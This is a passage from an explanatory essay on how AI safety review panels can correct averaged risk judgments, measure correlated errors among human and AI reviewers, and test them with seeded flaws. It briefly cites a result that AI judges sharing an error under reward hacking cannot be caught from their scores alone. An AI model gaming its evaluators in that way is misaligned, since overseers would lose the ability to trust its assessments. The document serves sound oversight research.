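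When the staff average the seven judgments, the summary still has half the weight, while each piece of private evidence has only a fourteenth. But the panel has eight equally informative pieces of evidence, so each should count for an eighth. If the summary suggests a 10 percent risk and the private evidence averages 30 percent, the average judgment is 20 percent. Weighting all eight pieces equally gives 27.5 percent, which would approach 30 percent as the number of reviewers grew.

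The staff usually cannot do this calculation, because they see the reviewers' judgments but not the private evidence behind them. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, found a way to estimate what that evidence adds, in which each reviewer gives a judgment and predicts the average judgment of the others.

A reviewer whose private evidence suggests 30 percent arrives at a judgment of 20 percent. Twenty percent is also the reviewer's best guess about what the others' private evidence suggests. The others have read the summary too, so the reviewer expects their judgments to fall halfway between 10 and 20 percent, at 15 percent.

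Let s be the risk that the summary suggests, t the average of the private evidence, and w the weight that each reviewer gives to private evidence. The average judgment f and the average prediction g are then:

f = (1 − w)s + wt

g = (1 − w)s + wf

The summary contributes the same amount to both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other, leaving f − g = w(t − f). Rearranging gives the average of the private evidence:

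t = f + (f − g)/w

In the example, this is 20 + (20 − 15)/0.5, or 30 percent. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) gives the general version of Palley and Soll's formula as f + (f − g)/(pw), where p is the share of reviewers who have private evidence. Here all of them do, so p is 1. The formula is an approximation for large groups, so it gives 30 percent rather than the 27.5 percent that would be ideal for seven reviewers.

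The staff rarely know w, and a bad guess can do harm. If they assumed 0.25 instead of 0.5, the formula would give 40 percent. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" avoids the need to guess by adding the difference between the average judgment and the average prediction only once, which gives 20 + (20 − 15), or 25 percent. Under the model's assumptions, this is the smallest correction that could be right. Rilling suggests adding the difference twice, which happens to give 30 percent here, and proves that in a large group this is the biggest correction of its kind that never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average.

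Rilling tested both versions on 12 datasets, including guesses about calories, grocery prices, biased coins and basketball games. Both had smaller errors than the plain average on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. In one coin experiment, each person saw some tosses that were shown to everyone and some that were private. The minimal pivot reduced the typical error there from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points. These groups had between 46 and 165 members, so the results may not apply to a panel of seven.

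The formula also rests on several assumptions that a safety panel may not meet:

- The reviewers start with the same beliefs and all see the same shared evidence.
- Their private evidence is equally good, does not lean in either direction, and has independent errors.
- They give each source the right weight, and they know how many of their colleagues have private evidence and how good it is.

Palley and Soll found that people's answers in the coin experiments tended toward 50 percent, and that the minimal pivot helped less when the true probability was close to 0 or 100 percent. The probability of a catastrophe is often close to zero, so the minimal pivot may help least with catastrophic risks.

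Averages have another problem besides shared information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that any average that gives fixed weights to at least two forecasts is under-confident. Suppose two reviewers start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80 percent. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify about 94 percent, but the average is still 80 percent.

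The correction is probably more useful to a safety panel as a warning than as a final estimate. If reviewers' own estimates are well above what they expect from their colleagues, some of them may have worrying evidence that they think the others lack, and the staff should ask what it is. In the example with six reassured reviewers, suppose all seven expect the others to average 5 percent. The minimal pivot then raises the panel's figure from 17 to 29 percent. The increase would be the same if the seventh reviewer had misread the log, so the panel still has to check it.

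No version of the correction can recover a fact that no reviewer saw. In the original network example, none of the three reviewers knew about the 45 successes. If each put the risk at 10 percent and expected the others to do the same, f and g would be equal and every version would give 10 percent. Every version would also give 10 percent if the summary were complete and the risk really were 10 percent. If the reviewers' private evidence has a common fault, perhaps because they all relied on the same outdated test, the correction makes the panel's estimate worse by giving that evidence more weight.

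## Checking afterwards whether the reviews were independent

A panel can follow all these procedures and still not know whether its members' errors were independent. It can't determine this from how often the members agreed unless somebody knows the right answers for at least some of the cases.

### What agreement scores leave out

Accurate reviewers and misled ones can agree equally often, as the earlier comparison of two pairs of reviewers showed. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally that when AI judges all share an error, nobody can identify it from their scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

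*Wrong Together* (2026) found shared errors in AI models that simulate people's answers to questions. About 58 percent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all the models, and adding the same error to every model's answers did not change the disagreement scores.

Measured agreement also depends on which score is used. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of scientists judge whether 908 criticisms of research papers were correct. The two scientists agreed on 86 percent of the criticisms. Two scores that correct for chance agreement gave very different results: Cohen's kappa, a common measure, was 0.28, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.82. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, and most of these criticisms were rated correct. It would also tend to be low for a panel that approves nearly every system, even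 if the reviewers usually agreed.

Analysts without an answer key can still look for contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked language models to judge opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model had accepted only the false claim, which without an answer key looks the same as accepting only the true one.

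A panel could check for contradictions by asking on one page of its form whether a model succeeds in more than 10 of 100 attempts, and several pages later whether it succeeds in 10 or fewer. But careful reviewers rarely contradict themselves, so this check would probably miss most of their shared errors.

### Calculating the correlation from known cases

The known cases can be old safety claims that later evidence has settled, or test material that somebody has prepared. In this invented table, three reviewers have judged ten such claims, and a 1 marks a wrong judgment:

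| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If two reviewers make a and b errors in n cases, and c of those errors fall on the same cases, the correlation between their errors is

r = (nc − ab) / √(a(n − a) × b(n − b))

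A and B each made three errors, two of them on the same claims, so r is (20 − 9)/21, or 0.52. The correlation between A and C is also 0.52. B and C share only one error, so their correlation is 0.05. The average is 0.37, and by the effective-number formula the three reviewers count as about 1.7 independent ones.

Ten cases are far too few for this correlation to mean much. If A and B had shared one error instead of two, it would have been 0.05 instead of 0.52. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.52 runs from −0.16 to 0.87, so their errors could be unrelated or almost always coincide. With 200 cases, the interval would run from 0.42 to 0.62. Kohli found that the estimate for nine AI judges stabilized at about 200 items, but a panel that reviews two systems a year would take 100 years to collect that many verdicts.

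Scoring individual claims instead of whole verdicts is a much faster way to reach 200 cases, since twenty summaries with ten claims each are enough. However, one confusing passage can cause several errors in the same summary, so these cases contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. To allow for this, an analyst can draw twenty summaries at random from the original twenty, with repeats allowed, recalculate the correlation, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which summaries the panel happened to judge, but not how a different set of reviewers would have done.

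Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. In the table, all three reviewers are marked wrong on claim 5. If the key was wrong instead, the average correlation falls from 0.37 to 0.17. Afrin and Shihab suggest measuring errors against two keys whose mistakes are unrelated. A panel could have two people establish the answers by different methods, then set aside the claims on which they disagree. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* audited its key and flagged 5.5 percent of the items, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5 percent.

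If questions have more than two possible answers, the analyst can also check whether reviewers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on one set of questions and 60 percent on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. Safety reviewers could compare their reasons in the same way, though this comparison requires even more data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* requires at least 30 questions that both models got wrong before it corrects this measure for chance. If two reviewers were both wrong on 15 percent of cases, they would have to judge about 200 cases to produce 30.

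A panel should report how often its members miss the same flaw as well as the correlation, because the correlation says nothing about how many flaws they miss. If two reviewers miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both miss about 15 percent. Halving the correlation lowers this to 12 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.3 and reducing each reviewer's misses to 20 percent lowers it to 9 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they read models' judgments from the models' internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell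 only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims both accepted rose slightly.

### Seeded flaws in medical papers

A panel can wait years for the truth about a real system. Placing known errors in test material and seeing which reviewers find them is quicker. Medical journals have done this for decades. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

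Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, even though some had received training between papers. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

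Reviewers caught biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other flaw in all three papers. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this flaw, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not reject one.

When some flaws are much easier to notice than others, extra reviewers help less than the average number of flaws found per reviewer suggests. If each of the nine flaws had the same 29 percent chance of detection, seven independent reviewers would together find about 8.2 of them. If each reviewer instead had a 60 percent chance of noticing each of three obvious flaws and a 13 percent chance of noticing each of the other six, the average reviewer would still find 2.58, but the seven together would find only about 6.7. A panel therefore needs to know who found which flaw.

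*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a related experiment in which reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68 percent did not realize that its results failed to support its conclusions. Unsupported conclusions are the mistake that matters most in a safety summary.

### Seeded flaws for AI reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues ran a more detailed test of twelve AI reviewing systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number that differed slightly between the abstract and the text, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. For each paper, they made three copies with about four errors each and a clean copy to measure false alarms.

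The best system in astrophysics found 71 percent of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81 percent. The results depended heavily on the instructions. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and fetch papers, found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when asked only for a referee's report and 61 percent when given detailed instructions.

Even then, it never fetched the papers that the astrophysics authors cited, and it found only 27 percent of the errors in how they described those papers. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, is required to read the cited papers, and it found 47 percent. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, which may account for some of the difference. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better. A safety panel should probably require reviewers to check the original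 records, since permitting them to do so may not be enough.

For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues also compared which astrophysics errors different reviewers caught. Correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For Skepthical and the well-instructed Claude Code, the correlation was 0.27 overall and close to zero for citation and numerical errors. Given their detection rates, the formula above implies that about 17 percent of the errors would get past both reviewers, compared with 11 percent if their misses were independent. Skepthical alone missed 29 percent, so adding the second reviewer still helped considerably.

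The scoring relied on other AI models, and a person checked it for only one paper. That person agreed with 96 percent of the decisions. In all five disagreements, the models had credited a reviewer with a detection that the person rejected.

### Running the test on a safety summary

A panel should tell its reviewers about the test and keep the planted flaws out of any document it will use for a real decision. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* followed a similar approach with trainee doctors. The organizers got permission from the journal and the authors, planted ten errors in each paper and published the full list. For a safety panel, the steps could be:

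1. Choose an old summary on which the decision is closed, or write a fictional one. Get the developer's permission and mark every page as test material.
2. Have somebody who will not review it plant the flaws and lodge a list of them with an outside party.
3. Tell reviewers that some copies contain planted flaws and others contain none.
4. Have each reviewer work alone and record every suspected flaw, with a page reference.
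5. Ask two people who do not know who wrote each review to compare it with the list.
6. Show the reviewers the list, publish it with the results and withdraw the test copies.

The panel should not use a system it is about to assess, because a reviewer might later remember a false claim and forget that it was false.

Some flaws should be visible in the summary itself, and others only in the records behind it:

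| Planted flaw | Where a reviewer could detect it |
|---|---|
| The claim covers a model with hacking software, but the test used none | The summary |
| A total counts one missing survey answer as a "no" | The individual answers |
| The summary omits a run with 45 successes | The log of all runs |
| The summary says staff checked 20 scores, but they checked 5 | The scoring records |

Reviewers who receive only the summary will miss nearly all of the last three. The organizer should report these flaws separately, because reviewers miss them for lack of access and not through careless reading. If every reviewer misses every flaw in a group, the correlation formula divides by zero, so only the count of joint misses is useful.

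The organizer should also test the flaws on a few people first, since it is hard to guess which ones are difficult to find. Zubeldia and colleagues classed typos as subtle and contradictions between methods and results as clear, but the AI reviewers found the typos more easily.

Reviewers may look harder when they know they are being tested. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences between their five groups, one of which was not told it was part of a study. But knowing about a study is different from knowing that somebody has planted errors, so a test the panel knows about may make it look better than it is in ordinary work.

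### Estimating how many flaws everyone missed

A panel can also estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say one reviewer finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer finds half of all flaws, those 10 must be half of a total of 20:

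12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, so about 4 remain.

This estimate works only if one reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw when the other has found it. Suppose the summary's headings steered both reviewers to the same passages, and they would have had only 4 flaws in common if they had read independently. The estimate should then have been 12 × 10 / 4, or 30 flaws, instead of 20. The reviewers have found 16, so 14 remain instead of 4. Dependence between the reviewers makes the review look 80 percent complete when it is only 53 percent complete.

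Flaws that are easy for everyone to notice also make the estimate too low, even if the reviewers never influence each other. Giving reviewers different evidence or tasks can make it too high, because their findings overlap less. When the numbers are small, a slight change in the overlap also shifts the estimate a lot. With 5 flaws in common it would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

Seeded flaws are a useful check because they work even if the reviewers are not independent. If the same two reviewers find 8 of 15 planted flaws in a test document, along with 16 real ones, they have probably found about 8/15 of the real flaws, which puts the total number of real flaws at about 30. This assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. When the two methods give very different estimates, the panel should not rely on the lower one.

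### How much human and AI reviewers overlap

Kim and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, measured how much reviews of real papers overlapped. They collected the official human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms. Kim and colleagues then used another AI model to identify criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper, and corrected the results for that model's error rate.

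Researchers compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. About 3 percent of these pairs matched when both reviewers were human, 5 percent when one was human and the other an AI, and 21 percent when both were AIs.

Part of this gap comes from the number of criticisms in each review. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and share two, 2 of 16 pairs match, or 12.5 percent. If they each make eight and share four, about 6 percent of pairs match, even though half of each reviewer's criticisms are shared in both cases. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may also have led the AI reviewers to choose the most obvious problems.

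The share of one reviewer's criticisms that another also made is easier to interpret. A second human reviewer made 26 percent of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer made 27 percent. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper behind 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 percent of cases. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82 percent of those as correct. One AI reviewer may therefore be a useful addition to a human panel, while a second and third would add less.

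If the human reviewers worked independently, the 26 percent overlap suggests that each made about a quarter of the criticisms that a reviewer could reasonably make. Reviewers detected similar shares of the planted errors in experiments by Godlee and colleagues (25 percent) and Schroter and colleagues (29 to 33 percent). Three such reviewers would together make about 59 percent of the possible criticisms. The true share is probably lower, because some problems are more obvious than others.

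### A direct trial

None of these studies tested whether a shared safety summary makes human reviewers miss the same flaws. A trial could randomly assign reviewers to three groups, all working from one file that contains a summary, the original records and some planted flaws:

- Full summary: each reviewer reads the whole file, with the developer's conclusion at the start.
- Delayed conclusion: each reviewer reads the same file but sees the conclusion only after recording a judgment.
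- Divided evidence: each reviewer sees the conclusion at the start but reads only two of the file's three parts.

Comparing the full-summary group with either of the other groups would then test only one change. If only the divided-evidence group received the original records, nobody could tell whether dividing the evidence or providing the records had helped.

Changing only the conclusion has been tried in medical peer review. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the methods higher in the positive one. A developer's reassuring conclusion might similarly make reviewers less critical.

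The trial should measure four outcomes, before reviewers discuss the case:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted flaws that each reviewer finds |
| Joint misses | Share that nobody in a group of three finds, compared with the share expected if misses were independent |
| False alarms | Mistaken objections to clean copies |
| Time | Hours that reviewers spend reading and staff spend preparing the material |

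The organizers can form every possible group of three on paper, as Basili and colleagues did with NASA's developers. In the divided-evidence condition, each group should include one reviewer for each pair of parts. A method that lowers joint misses but raises false alarms just as much may only have made reviewers more suspicious.

Such a trial would need many people. In Schroter and colleagues' first paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. If safety reviewers varied as much, a trial would need about 57 in each of its three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of one flaw in nine. There may not be 171 qualified people willing to take part. Each reviewer could instead judge several summaries under different conditions, in random order, which would require fewer people but more of each person's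 time.

### Records to keep

Even if a panel never runs a test, outsiders can check its independence later if it keeps the right records:

- every version of the shared summary, including changes that the developer requested
- what each reviewer received and when, and what they already knew about the developer's conclusion
- each reviewer's judgments before and after discussion, with reasons and probabilities
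- every suspected flaw, who reported it and whether it proved to be real
- requests for more evidence, and the developer's answers or refusals
- the model version, instructions and tools of any AI reviewer
- the list of planted flaws and the results of any test
- what later happened with the system, and who decided which judgments had been right

The panel should record findings it rejected, because one of them may later prove correct. It should also set a date to revisit the case, perhaps a year after the verdict, or nobody may fill in the last item.

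If replacing names with numbers would not keep individual grades confidential, the panel could give the full records to an outside auditor, who would publish the correlation, the number of cases behind it and the rate of joint misses.
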